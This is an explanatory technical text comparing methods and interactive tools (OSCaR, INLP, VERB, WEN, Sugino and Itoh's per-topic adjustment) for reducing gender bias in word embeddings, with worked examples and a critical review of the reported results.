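Words on the other side of the gender direction follow the same pattern, and two words that point in opposite directions turn by the same amount. The turn is zero along the gender direction, rises to its maximum at the occupation direction, and falls to zero again at the opposite end of the gender axis.

Suppose the gender and occupation directions are 60 degrees apart, so the occupation direction has to turn by 30 degrees. The table shows what happens to other words in the plane, with each vector at length 1. Positive gender components are male and negative ones female.

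| Position of the word | Angle before | Turn | Angle after | Gender component before | Gender component after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the gender direction | 10° | 5° | 15° | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Near the occupation direction, male side | 50° | 25° | 75° | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| On the occupation direction | 60° | 30° | 90° | 0.50 | 0 |
| Just past the occupation direction | 70° | 27.5° | 97.5° | 0.34 | −0.13 |
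| Well towards the female end | 120° | 15° | 135° | −0.50 | −0.71 |

"Grandpa" keeps its gender because, like the vector in the first row, it would lie close to the gender direction. That direction doesn't move, so the vector turns by only 5 degrees and keeps nearly all of its gender component. "Grandma" lies near the opposite end and also turns very little. Unlike Hard Debiasing, OSCaR doesn't need either word on a list.

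OSCaR makes occupation as a whole independent of gender, but the last two rows show that it doesn't do this for each individual job. An occupation at 70 degrees goes from leaning male to leaning slightly female, and one at 120 degrees, which already leaned female, ends up leaning further female. A user who only checked that the gender and occupation directions were at right angles would miss this.

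VERB's example uses eight gendered words, such as "he", "hers" and "woman", and eight occupations, such as "engineer" and "receptionist". In the starting PCA view, "maid" lies in the female direction and "engineer" in the male one. VERB then rotates the view to the plane of the gender and occupation directions, with gender along the horizontal axis. This is the best view for following OSCaR, because OSCaR changes the vectors only within this plane.

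As the occupation direction rotates towards the vertical, "programmer" moves with the other technical jobs, while "grandpa" and "grandma" keep their male–female relationship. The final PCA view still shows the two directions at right angles. Rathore and colleagues report no apparent stereotype among the occupations in this view, but they give no score for the example.

### Why PCA directions suit OSCaR

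Rathore and colleagues got more intuitive results from OSCaR with PCA directions, which need only one list of occupations. Two-means needs a second list for contrast, and the choice of that list can change what the direction means. If the user compares "engineer, banker" with "nurse, maid", the result may be close to the gender direction. Comparing occupations with animals gives a direction that depends partly on the animals.

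This explanation is reasonable, but the finding comes from looking at plots. PCA can also fail for gender, as in the previous section, where the direction it found mostly captured royalty. The pronouns in VERB's OSCaR example are safer seed words than "king" and "queen".

In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vectorized Language Representations with Iterative Orthogonalization*, Aboagye, Zheng and colleagues (2023) go further than OSCaR by making the concepts fully orthogonal, which they say earlier approaches do not achieve, and by handling more than two concepts. OSCaR probably falls short partly because it turns each occupation by a different amount, so a direction recomputed from the moved words may not be at exactly 90 degrees.

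### How much bias and gender information remained

Dev and colleagues compared the four methods on 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, using "he" and "she" to define gender. They ran WEAT on occupations and also applied its formula to words where a gender difference is correct, such as male and female names. A high score on this second test is good because it means the vectors have kept valid information.

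They also trained language inference programs on each set of vectors and tested them on two kinds of sentence pairs. "The doctor bought a bagel" neither implies nor contradicts "The woman bought a bagel", so the correct answer is neutral, and a program that gives another answer may be relying on a stereotype. But "The lady bought a bagel" implies "The woman bought a bagel", and a program trained on debiased vectors should still recognise this.

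| Method | WEAT, occupations (0 is best) | Gender information in names (higher is better) | Neutral pairs answered correctly | Valid gender inferences answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.768 | 1.874 | 29.6% | 96.7% |
| Linear Projection | 0.618 | 1.389 | 39.7% | 86.5% |
| Hard Debiasing | 0.241 | 0.822 | 32.7% | 89.1% |
| INLP | 0.495 | 0.873 | 53.9% | 79.3% |
| OSCaR | 0.235 | 1.543 | 41.4% | 91.1% |

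INLP stopped the most stereotyped inferences, but it also lost more valid inferences than any other method. Hard Debiasing had a low WEAT score but removed more than half of the gender information in names. Dev and colleagues attribute this to its word lists, which contain only some names, and point out that names don't come in pairs that the program could equalise.

OSCaR had the best balance, though its advantage is smaller than it looks in the table. Its developers ran the comparison, and the tests focus on occupations, the one association they had set OSCaR to correct. They used different occupation words for the correction and the tests, which makes the result more credible. On two WEAT tests that did not involve occupations, OSCaR scored 0.170 for work and home and 0.307 for mathematics and art, almost the same as Linear Projection's 0.168 and 0.282. But the word lists for Hard Debiasing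 and INLP overlapped with some of the test words, which may have helped those two methods.

The results also don't transfer exactly to VERB's example, because Dev and colleagues kept the occupation direction fixed and rotated the gender direction, while VERB does the reverse. In Dev and colleagues' version, "he" and "grandpa" rotate together and occupations hardly move. A user who cares most about leaving one group of words unchanged should enter that group's concept first.

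### The four methods compared

The table describes the methods as VERB applies them, with gender as the concept to correct.

| Method | What the user supplies | Words changed | Information kept | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Projection | Seed words for gender | Every word with a gender component | Everything at right angles to the gender direction | "Matriarch" no longer implies "woman" |
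| Hard Debiasing | Seed words for two opposite groups and a list of pairs | Every word with a gender component, except the seed words | The gender of seed words and listed pairs | Names and other gendered words on no list lose their gender |
| INLP | Two word lists, ideally long, and a maximum number of rounds | Every word with a component along any removed direction | Whatever lies outside the removed directions | Later rounds remove meanings unrelated to gender |
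| OSCaR | Seed words for gender and for a second concept, such as occupation | Words with a component in the plane of the two directions, except those exactly along the gender axis | Both concepts and everything outside the plane | Single occupations can keep a stereotype or move further towards it |

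## VERB: measured results and user feedback

All four debiasing methods in VERB rely on a concept direction, so a poor direction limits all of them. While building the tool, Rathore and colleagues noticed how much the standard directions differed and devised a new way to find a direction, which they tested with three measures of bias. They also tried VERB on vectors for restaurants and asked more than 30 people for feedback on it.

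### Searching for a better direction

The new method starts from two-means, which takes the difference between the averages of two groups of seed words, and then adjusts the two averages. The seed words in the experiment were first names that belong mostly to men or mostly to women, such as "Jack" and "Susan". With m as the male average and f as the female one, the search works like this:

1. Take a male name with the vector x and draw a straight line from m to x. Each point on the line is (1 − α)m + αx, where α runs from 0 (stay at m) to 1 (go all the way to x).
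2. For any such point, compute the direction from f to that point, remove it from the vectors with Linear Projection, and compute WEAT on the result.
3. Find the α that gives the lowest WEAT score and move m there.
4. Repeat this with the next male name, starting from the new m. After the last one, keep m fixed and move f towards each female name in the same way.

Rathore and colleagues found two rounds of this sufficient.

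Step 3 uses golden-section search, a standard way to find the lowest point of a curve without knowing its slope. The program computes the score at α = 0.38 and α = 0.62. If the score at 0.38 is lower, it discards everything above 0.62; otherwise it discards everything below 0.38. It then divides the remaining range in the same proportions. One of the two new test points always matches an old one, so each further step requires computing only one new WEAT score. After ten steps, the remaining range is less than 1 per cent of the original.

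The search works reliably only if the score falls to a single lowest point and then rises again. Rathore and colleagues don't show that WEAT behaves this way. If the curve has two dips, the search may stop at the shallower one.

In the two-number embedding, where the first number is gender and the second is royalty, the average of "man" and "king" is (1, 2) and the average of "woman" and "queen" is (−1, 1). Their difference is (2, 1), so the gender direction includes some royalty. If the search moves the male average halfway towards "man", to (1, 1), the difference becomes (2, 0), which is pure gender. The male average is then three quarters "man" and one quarter "king".

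The search in effect sets how much each seed word counts, but it can't make up for a bad list. If every male seed word referred to royalty and every female one to commoners, no choice of weights would remove royalty from the direction.

### What the user does

People choose the seed words, and the program carries out the remaining steps. Rathore and colleagues call VERB "essential" for choosing them because its plot shows users how the names line up with the words in the WEAT lists. A typical problem is a name that is also an ordinary word, such as "Hope", which Dev and Phillips left out for this reason. People also choose the WEAT lists, which determine what the search treats as bias.

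The search doesn't use the plot. The control panel that Rathore and colleagues describe doesn't include the search, only the four standard direction methods. They present the method as interactive, but the interaction ends once the user has chosen the words.

### The comparison

Rathore and colleagues compared the new direction with three standard ones. For all four, they used the same names as seed words and changed the vectors with Linear Projection. They left out paired PCA because the names don't form natural pairs. They removed the classifier normal once, rather than repeatedly as INLP does.

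| Direction removed | ECT (1 is best) | WEAT with adjectives (0 is best) | Neutral answers in the inference test (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.773 | 1.587 | 0.297 |
| PCA | 0.905 | 1.17 | 0.346 |
| Two-means | 0.912 | 1.102 | 0.379 |
| Classifier normal | 0.872 | 0.951 | 0.383 |
| Iterative search | 0.966 | 0.902 | 0.386 |

The search had tuned its direction on a WEAT test with names and stereotyped occupations. For the WEAT column, Rathore and colleagues instead used adjectives, with "strong", "intelligent", "brave" and "important" in one group and "pretty", "beautiful", "shy" and "homely" in the other. ECT checks whether the averages of the male and female words rank a list of occupations similarly. The last column comes from a test in which a program compares two sentences.

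The new direction has the best score in every column, but a lot of measured bias remains. The WEAT score of 0.902 is 57 per cent of the original. In the inference test, the program should always answer "neutral", but it does so for well under half of the sentence pairs. Only ECT, which depends only on the order of the words, comes close to its ideal value.

The measures also rank the other directions differently. The classifier normal is last of the four on ECT but a close second on WEAT. Users who each relied on a single measure could easily pick different directions.

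### Why the test words have to be different

Rathore and colleagues write that two-means would have scored a perfect 1 on ECT if they had used the test's own male and female words to define the direction. This follows from the formula for Linear Projection.

Let m and f be the averages of the two groups and v the two-means direction. Linear Projection applies the same linear rule to every vector, so the average of the changed words equals the changed average:

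m' = m − (v · m) v

f' = f − (v · f) v

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

m' − f' = (m − f) − (v · (m − f)) v

Two-means defines v as (m − f) / |m − f|, so m − f is the same as |m − f| v. Since v has length 1, the dot product v · (m − f) is just |m − f|. Therefore

m' − f' = |m − f| v − |m − f| v = 0

The two averages are now the same vector, so ECT is 1 for any embedding and any list of occupations, however biased the embedding was originally.

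The royalty example shows that ECT can be perfect even when "man" and "woman" remain far apart. With "man, king" and "woman, queen" as both seed and test words, Linear Projection moves the average of each pair to (−0.6, 1.2), so ECT is 1. But "man" ends up at (0.2, −0.4) and "woman" at (−0.2, 0.4). These vectors point in opposite directions, so any word close to one is far from the other.

The two-means score of 0.912 in the table is more informative than a perfect score would have been, because the direction was defined using names and tested on words such as "brother" and "sister".

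The search needs separate test words even more than two-means does, because it can adjust the weight of every name to suit the WEAT lists. It may overfit, finding weights that work for those words but fail for the rest of the vocabulary. Rathore and colleagues warn of this and changed the WEAT lists for that reason.

But their precaution covers only part of the comparison. The search tuned its direction on occupations, and both ECT and the inference test also use occupations. Rathore and colleagues don't report how much the lists overlap. The adjectives are the cleanest test, and on them the search beats the classifier normal by 0.049, using two lists of four words each. Rathore and colleagues give no uncertainty range for this result, and replacing a word or two might change which method scores better.

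### The inference test

Dev, Li and colleagues devised the sentence test in *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (2019) because software seldom uses the cosine between two words directly. It usually passes the vectors through several layers of calculation, so a bias that looks small in the vectors might have a large effect on the output, or the other way round.

The test uses natural language inference, the same task as in the OSCaR experiments. For each pair of sentences, the program assigns probabilities to three answers: implied, contradicted and neutral. Dev and colleagues wrote the first sentence of each pair in the form "The accountant ate a bagel", then made the second by replacing only the occupation with a gendered word such as "man" or "lady". After removing occupations that are gendered by definition, such as "nun" and "salesman", they used 164 occupations,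 27 verbs, 184 objects and six gendered words to generate more than two million pairs.

With ordinary GloVe vectors, the program's answers depended heavily on gender. The answers it rated most likely were that "The driver owns a cabinet" implies "The man owns a cabinet" (50 per cent) and contradicts "The woman owns a cabinet" (65 per cent). It gave a 98 per cent probability that a nurse who can afford a wagon is a lady.

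Dev and colleagues argue that these are not just ordinary mistakes. The same program got about 87 per cent of the answers right on a standard inference benchmark but chose "neutral" for only 39 per cent of the occupation pairs. Removing the direction from "he" to "she" raised that share to 52 per cent, while removing random directions left it at about 40 per cent. Accuracy on the benchmark did not fall.

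So the vectors do cause some of the wrong answers. But the program may also have picked up stereotypes from its training sentences, and no change to the vectors would remove those. The score also counts errors unrelated to gender, so a score of 0.386 doesn't mean that 61 per cent of the answers are sexist. For example, if the program answered that "The accountant ate a bagel" implies both "The man ate a bagel" and "The woman ate a bagel", both answers would count as errors even though it treated men and women the same.

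The number in VERB's table is also ambiguous. Rathore and colleagues describe it as the fraction of pairs that the program classifies as neutral, but they call it "Net Neutral", which is Dev and colleagues' name for the average probability of a neutral answer. These can differ, because a pair with a 40 per cent probability of neutral, and 35 and 25 per cent for the other two answers, counts as 1 in the fraction but only 0.4 in the average. For the original GloVe vectors in the 2019 study, the fraction was 0.394 and the average was 0.387, so the mix-up probably matters little here.

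The small size of the improvement is a bigger problem for the new method. In this column, the search is only 0.003 better than the classifier normal. Removing random directions in the 2019 study changed the fraction by 0.011 and the average probability by 0.025, so this difference could easily be noise.

The search may not improve on a direction defined by only "he" and "she". In the OSCaR experiments, Linear Projection with those two seed words raised the share of neutral answers from 29.6 to 39.7 per cent, slightly above the 38.6 per cent for the optimised names in VERB's table. This comparison assumes a similar set-up, which the nearly identical starting scores suggest.

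The table shows that the choice of direction matters, since PCA does worse than the new method on every measure, but the evidence for preferring the search to the classifier normal or a pair of pronouns is weak. Every method used the same names, so the comparison can't show whether choosing names with the help of a plot reduces bias.

### Restaurants instead of words

VERB also works on vectors that don't represent words. Rathore and colleagues tried it on a global payment company's data on 70 million merchants and 260 million customers in the United States between December 2017 and June 2019. Word2vec learned the vectors by treating each merchant as a word and each customer's sequence of purchases as a document. Two restaurants get similar vectors if they attract the same kinds of customers, who also visit the same kinds of other businesses.

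Most people eat near where they live, so the restaurant vectors mainly reflect location. In VERB's plot, restaurants from the Los Angeles area were on the left and those from the San Francisco Bay Area were on the right. This is a nuisance for restaurant recommendation software, because a customer from San Francisco who likes ramen may want ramen in Los Angeles too.

The team entered a few restaurants from each area as seed words. According to the 2021 preprint, they found the direction between the two areas with two-means and removed it with Linear Projection. The new PCA view then showed the restaurants in seven groups: Chinese, ramen, Korean barbecue, doughnuts, pizza, burgers and hot dogs, and the diner chain Denny's. The groups included evaluation restaurants that the team had not used to define the direction.

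The differences in cuisine were in the vectors from the start, as gender was in the royalty example. Removing location is a good use of the tool. It is easier to judge than most debiasing because the software can look up a restaurant's address separately, so nobody needs the location in the vectors.

But the example consists of two pictures, and Rathore and colleagues don't measure how much location information remained in the other dimensions or whether the recommendations improved. A team with four of the same members measured both on the same payment data, using a different method. In *Constrained Non-Affine Alignment of Embeddings* (2019), Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained a neural network to change the vectors from one city until a second network could no longer distinguish them from those of another city. A penalty kept each vector close to its original direction.

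A linear classifier's score for separating merchants in Los Angeles from those in San Francisco fell from 0.88 to about 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The score for recognising a merchant's type of business fell only from 0.64 to 0.62.

Wang and colleagues then recommended Los Angeles restaurants to about 10,000 customers from San Francisco and compared the suggestions with the places the customers visited. The match rose from 60.4 to 63.6 per cent. A competing method restricted to a linear change also made the cities harder to separate but did not improve the recommendations. So a clear drop in location information doesn't guarantee a better result, and VERB's plots can't show whether Linear Projection would have helped.

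### What users thought of VERB

The preprint reported comments from seven people. By the journal version, Rathore and colleagues had heard from four groups:

- eight people who attended tutorials on VERB at two AI conferences
- two computer science students who worked with embeddings
- two industry researchers who used the merchant vectors every day
- more than 20 research scientists and doctoral students at a research institute, who filled in a questionnaire

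The researchers first explained the tool to each group. The tutorial attendees then had several hours to explore it, and the students and industry researchers had a couple of days.

The comments were positive. Four of the five attendees at the second conference said VERB had changed their views on bias in word representations. One said they had not known that debiasing could be so accessible. An industry researcher said the smooth animations had made the process concrete for her and helped her understand the merchant data.

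Several people wanted to see debiasing methods side by side, which VERB can't do. Some didn't know Hard Debiasing well and asked for short videos or links that explain the methods. One attendee asked for a way to load other embeddings. VERB already had this feature, but it was evidently hard to find.

The questionnaire produced 20 valid responses. Half the respondents described themselves as knowledgeable about bias and fairness. The respondents rated four statements on a five-point scale, and nobody disagreed with any of them.

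| Statement, shortened | Neutral | Mostly agree | Completely agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERB is better than the tools I used before at identifying biases | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| The process is intuitive and helps me understand and compare methods | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| I feel engaged and am confident in verifying the quality of debiased embeddings | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| VERB is easily accessible and user-friendly | 3 | 10 | 7 |

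All four statements praise VERB, which makes it easy to agree out of politeness. Rathore and colleagues admit that the wording may have hinted at the answers they expected. Some statements also combine two questions. A respondent who enjoyed using the tool but wasn't sure how to check an embedding had no good way to respond to the third statement.

The participants were also volunteers, and the researchers guided them through the sessions, explaining the debiasing methods and giving detailed instructions. If someone understood Linear Projection better afterwards, that may have been due as much to the explanation as to the plot. The study had no control group that got the same explanation with static diagrams or a table of scores, which would have helped to separate the two effects. In the first statement, participants do make a comparison, but with whatever tools they had each used before.

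The high score for the third statement deserves the most caution. Nineteen of the 20 respondents said they were confident in verifying debiased embeddings, but nobody tested whether they could do so. Linear Projection lines up the words even when the direction is poor, so the display could give a user unwarranted confidence.

The feedback is better evidence for VERB as a teaching tool. People with different backgrounds found it clear, and it is now part of an exhibit for about 7,000 high school students a year in and around Utah. Rathore and colleagues haven't tested whether the students learn more from it than from a lecture.

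None of the studies compared the debiasing decisions people make with and without VERB's plot. A simple experiment could give two groups the same embedding and the same long list of possible seed words, some of them misleading, such as "king" without "queen". One group would see VERB's plot, and the other would see only WEAT scores and lists of nearest neighbours. The researchers would then measure the bias left by each person's choices, using words that neither group had seen. Rathore and colleagues list statistical user studies as future work.

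## Word Embeddings Navigator: moving chosen words by hand

The Word Embeddings Navigator (WEN), a web application from Los Alamos National Laboratory, changes only the vectors of words that the user selects, whereas VERB changes the whole table even when only 30 words are on the screen. Someone who thinks "science" lies too far from "she" can use WEN to move the two closer without changing any other vectors.

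Powell and colleagues originally built WEN to study how words change over time. They added editing because vectors trained on small collections of text missed relationships that were obvious to subject experts. They think library curators, who know their own collections, are in a good position to find and correct such problems, including gender bias.

### Search, navigate, visualise, adjust

The user works in WEN in a cycle of four steps: searching for a word, following links from one result to the next, viewing the results as a picture, and adjusting some of the vectors. The next search uses the changed vectors, so the user can check the effect and edit again.

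A search in the Word Embeddings Navigator (WEN) can start from one word, two words combined, the difference between two words, or an analogy. *Human-in-the-Loop Refinement of Word Embeddings* (Powell, Sentz and Klein, 2021) reports searches with an early version on Google's news vectors. The top five results for "he" and "nurse" included "doctor", "X-ray technician" and "medic". For "she" and "nurse", they were "woman", "mother" and three kinds of nurse. The comparison points to a stereotype, but WEN doesn't compute a bias score, so the user has to decide whether it needs correcting.

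Three views help the user choose what to edit:

- The **t-SNE plot** shows the nearest neighbours of the search word as points. A word that sits apart from others of its kind is a candidate for an edit, but t-SNE can misplace words, so the user should check the cosines in the results list first.
- The **Sankey diagram** links the search word to its neighbours, and those to their own neighbours, with wider bands for higher similarity. It shows which links are weak enough to need strengthening.
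- The **network view** shows the same two levels without the similarities, but draws each word only once. A word with many links has many close relationships that an edit could disturb.

None of these views has a gender axis like VERB's. A user can see that "nurse" has female neighbours, but not where all the occupations lie between "he" and "she".

After an edit, WEN draws a radar plot with one spoke for each word involved and two outlines, one for the old cosine distances and one for the new. In one example, the user moves "mexico" closer to the names of other countries. The plot shows how much the distances changed and whether some of the chosen words are still far apart. It leaves out all other words, so the user has to run new searches to find side effects.

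### Retrofitting, with the user in place of the dictionary

WEN's edits are based on retrofitting, a method for improving word vectors with a dictionary of synonyms. Faruqui, Dodge and colleagues (2014), in *Retrofitting Word Vectors to Semantic Lexicons*, wanted each word to move closer to its synonyms without straying far from its original position. For a word with the original vector o and synonyms with the vectors n1, n2 and so on, the new vector q should minimise

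α|q − o|² + Σ β|q − n|²

where the sum runs over the synonyms. The weight α holds the word in place, and the weights β pull it towards the synonyms. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update formula:

q = (αo + Σ βn) / (α + Σ β)

Faruqui and colleagues set α to 1 and each β to 1 divided by the number of synonyms. The formula then becomes

q = ½ (o + average of the synonyms)

so the word moves halfway to the average of its synonyms. The synonyms have synonyms too and also move, so the program goes through the dictionary about ten times, always using the latest n but the original o.

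Applying the method to GloVe vectors with synonyms from the dictionary WordNet raised their accuracy on a synonym test by 5.1 percentage points, but lowered it by 12.4 points on a test of grammatical relations such as "walking" and "walked".

WEN uses the same formula, but with words the user chooses instead of synonyms. *Interactive Re-Fitting as a Technique for Improving Word Embeddings* (Powell and Sentz, 2020) introduced this idea, with two kinds of edit. One moves a single word towards a list of others, which stay where they are. The other moves all the words in a set towards each other.

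### Moving "engineer" towards "she"

In the three-number toy embedding, "engineer" is (0.3, 0.4, 0.866) and "she" is (−0.8, 0.6, 0). If the user moves "engineer" towards "she", its new vector is the midpoint:

½ (0.3 − 0.8, 0.4 + 0.6, 0.866 + 0) = (−0.25, 0.5, 0.433)

The table shows the cosines after this edit and two alternatives, each starting from the original vectors.

| Edit | "Engineer" and "he" | "Engineer" and "she" | "Nurse" and "she" |
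|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0 | 0.50 |
| "Engineer" moves towards "she" | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| "Engineer" moves towards both pronouns | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| "Engineer" and "she" move towards each other | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The first edit overshoots, taking "engineer" from a male lean of 0.48 to a female lean of 0.57. Moving the word towards both pronouns is safer, but only narrows the gap from 0.48 to 0.35. An exact balance would need a β of 0.375 instead of 1, but Powell and colleagues don't describe a way for users to set the weights.

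In the last edit, moving "she" towards "engineer" also moves it towards "nurse", because both are occupations. The user wanted to weaken one stereotype about women's jobs but has strengthened another. The radar plot wouldn't show this, because "nurse" wasn't part of the edit.

WEN also can't push words apart. To weaken the link between "nurse" and "she", the user has to pull one of them towards something else, such as "nurse" towards "he". Powell and colleagues suggest adding a method that separates words.

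Edits to real vectors can be just as drastic. Powell, Sentz and Klein first moved "physics", "science" and four other scientific terms towards each other, which raised the cosine similarity between "physics" and "science" from 0.59 to 0.87. They then moved "science" towards five more fields, including anthropology and zoology.

Before the edits, the ten nearest neighbours of "science" included odd entries such as "bionic prosthetic fingers" and "impeach USADA". Afterwards, all ten were scientific fields, which the researchers considered far more reasonable. But they had picked eight of those ten words for the edits, so the improvement was largely a result of their word choices. "Mathematics" and "scientific" dropped out of the top ten.

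### Editing words or removing a direction

Linear Projection applies one rule to the whole vocabulary. If the direction is good, it also corrects occupations that the user never thought of, but it can damage words such as "matriarch". WEN changes only the vectors of words that someone edits, so it leaves "matriarch" intact but also leaves in place any stereotypes that nobody has noticed.

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) argue for moving words rather than removing a direction. Removing a direction mostly leaves words among the same neighbours, so they expected it to improve WEAT scores without changing how software behaves. They instead pulled pairs such as "she" and "analyst" together and pushed pairs such as "she" and "housekeeper" apart, and confirmed with plots that the clusters changed.

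This supports the principle behind WEN more than the tool itself, because the experiments moved 200 to 400 words at a time. The effects were smaller with only the words in the WEAT lists. Even with the long lists, a better WEAT score didn't reliably mean less bias in the finished software.

Editing chosen words can still work well when the problem is specific. *Implicit Priors Editing in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Token Adjustment* (2024) applies a similar idea to a program that generates images from text. After the edit, the share of women fell from 81 to 58 per cent in the program's pictures of teachers and rose from 6 to 40 per cent in its pictures of CEOs. These figures are more convincing than a change in cosines because they describe the program's output.

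### The New York Times experiment

Powell and colleagues tested WEN on almost 1.8 million *New York Times* articles. They divided the articles into four periods and trained a separate word2vec embedding on each. The embeddings use 100 numbers per word and have vocabularies of roughly 350,000 to 440,000 words.

They measured gender bias with the science–arts version of WEAT, in which a positive score means that science words lean male and arts words lean female. They compared three strategies:

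1. **Pronouns.** Search for "science" and refit it with "she", "her" and "hers".
2. **Female names.** Search for "mary", select all the results, and refit them with "science" and "scientist".
3. **Combined.** Apply the pronoun strategy, then the name strategy.

For comparison, they ran Hard Debiasing on the original vectors. This method removes the gender direction from most of the vocabulary. The table gives the WEAT scores.

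| Period | Original | Pronouns | Female names | Combined | Hard Debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–1991 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 1992–1996 | 1.03 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 1997–2001 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 2002–2006 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The pronoun strategy lowered the scores by only 8 to 12 per cent. The name strategy lowered them more than Hard Debiasing did in the first and last periods, but its reductions ranged from 14 per cent in 1992–1996 to 54 per cent in 2002–2006. Hard Debiasing was steadier, with reductions of 32 to 45 per cent.

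Combining two edits that each lower the score can work less well than using one alone. In 2002–2006, the score was 0.34 with the name edit alone but 0.51 when the pronoun edit came first. A user wouldn't notice this without a score in the tool.

### Edited words in the scored lists

Powell and colleagues don't list the words behind their WEAT scores, but they used WEFE, the Python library for measuring bias. WEFE includes the word lists from the original WEAT study, and WEFE's *Quick Start* guide runs the science–arts test with male and female terms, not names. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues give these lists for the test:

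- **Science:** science, technology, physics, chemistry, Einstein, NASA, experiment, astronomy
- **Arts:** poetry, art, Shakespeare, dance, literature, novel, symphony, drama
- **Male:** brother, father, uncle, grandfather, son, he, his, him
- **Female:** sister, mother, aunt, grandmother, daughter, she, hers, her

If Powell and colleagues used these lists, all four words in the pronoun strategy were also in the test. "Science" is one of the eight science words, and "she", "her" and "hers" are three of the eight female words. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), which also studies *New York Times* text, has a slightly different version of the lists that contains the same four words.

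The name strategy overlaps less with the lists, which include neither "scientist" nor any female first name. But that makes its result even more doubtful, because the score depends on only 32 vectors, and "science" is the only edited word among them unless the search for "mary" also returned a word such as "sister". If it didn't, the whole drop from 0.74 to 0.34 would come from moving one vector.

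Moving one word can lower the WEAT score. Suppose four of the eight science words lean male by 0.08, four of the eight arts words lean female by 0.08, and the rest are neutral. The WEAT score is 1.41. If the user moves "science" from 0.08 on the male side to 0.08 on the female side, the score falls to 1.08, although the other 15 words are as biased as before.

So the experiment shows that users can change a WEAT score by editing a word in the test, but not that the link between men and science became weaker in general. Hard Debiasing has the stronger result here, even where its score is higher, because it also changes science words outside the test.

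The usual remedy, separate evaluation words, works differently for WEN because the cosine between two unedited words can't change. A test without any edited words would give exactly the same score before and after the edits. The standard mathematics–arts test, for example, contains neither "science" nor "scientist", and the name strategy would probably leave its score unchanged. Powell and colleagues measured this bias at 0.84 to 1.10 before the edits but give no scores for it afterwards.

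A fairer test of a local edit would compare the edited word with words not used in the edit. After moving "science" towards "she", a user could check whether it is now equally close to "aunt" and "uncle". Moving "science" towards a few unrelated words would be a useful control, because that might also weaken its male association. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) criticises bias studies for using short word lists and leaving out such neutral comparisons.

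The science–arts score is also a poor predictor of bias in some uses of the vectors. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) compared WEAT scores with gender bias in software that works out whom a pronoun refers to. The correlations were 0.83 to 0.91 when WEAT used the same occupations as the software test, but only −0.21 to 0.07 when it used the science–arts lists.

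### Users' own biases, scale and undoing edits

Powell and colleagues warn that users have unconscious stereotypes of their own and may replace one bias with another. They recommend that users first take an online test of implicit bias and that several people contribute to the decisions. Involving several people seems more useful, because knowing about a bias doesn't tell a user how far to move a word such as "engineer".

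Users can also try to correct a bias that the vectors don't have. In their 2020 demonstration, Powell and Sentz moved "she" closer to "female", "woman", "women" and "science" in vectors trained on the laboratory's technical reports. They were simulating a correction, and noted that these vectors didn't have the gender bias it addressed. A user who made the same edit because of a general belief about science and gender could introduce a new bias.

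The *New York Times* experiment doesn't show how often such mistakes happen, since the researchers chose the edits themselves. Researchers could ask several people to correct the same embedding separately, then compare the edits. Large differences would suggest that the result depends more on the user than on the vectors.

Powell and colleagues doubt that WEN would scale to correcting bias in large embeddings and recommend it for experiments with smaller ones trained on local collections. Even those can be too large to correct by hand. The 2002–2006 embedding has 426,894 words, so editing 1,000 of them would change only about 0.2 per cent.

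WEN logs the time and the old and new vectors for every edit, but in the 2022 version users can't yet undo an edit from this log. Reversing the latest edit should be simple, because WEN only has to restore the old vector. Earlier edits are harder to reverse because later ones can depend on them. For example, if a user moves "science" towards "physics" and then towards "anthropology", removing only the first move means recalculating the second. Until WEN can do this, users can keep a copy of the original table, but restoring it removes all their edits, including the good ones.

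## Sugino and Itoh: choosing how much bias to remove in each category

Sugino and Itoh (2025) treat words in groups, an approach between editing single words, as in WEN, and changing the whole vocabulary at once. In *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding*, they choose separately how much of the gender component to remove from words about politics, science, business, sports and entertainment. They tried this at Ochanomizu University in Tokyo on Japanese word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia. They argue that people disagree about what counts as gender bias, and that removing all of it can also destroy meaning.

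### Removing part of the gender component

The method adapts Hard Debiasing. It leaves out words with gender in their meaning, such as "mother", and changes every other noun by the formula

x' = x − θ (g · x) g

where g is the gender direction, with length 1. The number θ (theta) sets the share of the gender component to remove. At 0 the vector stays as it is, and at 1 the whole component goes, as in Hard Debiasing. This is what happens to "engineer" in the three-number toy embedding:

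| θ | New vector | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.30, 0.4, 0.866) | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | (0.15, 0.4, 0.866) | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | (0.09, 0.4, 0.866) | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 1 | (0, 0.4, 0.866) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced a partial method, "soft" debiasing, alongside Hard Debiasing. It applies a single transformation to the whole embedding table, chosen to shrink the gender component of neutral words while keeping the dot products between words close to their original values. A parameter sets the balance between these two goals. At the setting they tried, the soft version removed less bias than the hard one.

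Dev and Phillips vary the share of bias they remove according to each word's distance from the gender axis. Their three variants scored 0.569 to 0.571 on analogies, only slightly above the 0.565 for full removal, and had slightly worse WEAT scores. Sugino and Itoh add a way to vary the share by topic and to chart the drawbacks of each choice.

### From plots of words to topics

Sugino and Itoh began by visualising gender bias in word embeddings in *単語埋め込みのジェンダーバイアスの可視化* (2023). They searched Japanese vectors for pairs of related words that lean in opposite directions, such as "real name", which leaned male, and "former surname", which leaned female. Some words leaned male when written in the katakana script and female when written in the hiragana script.

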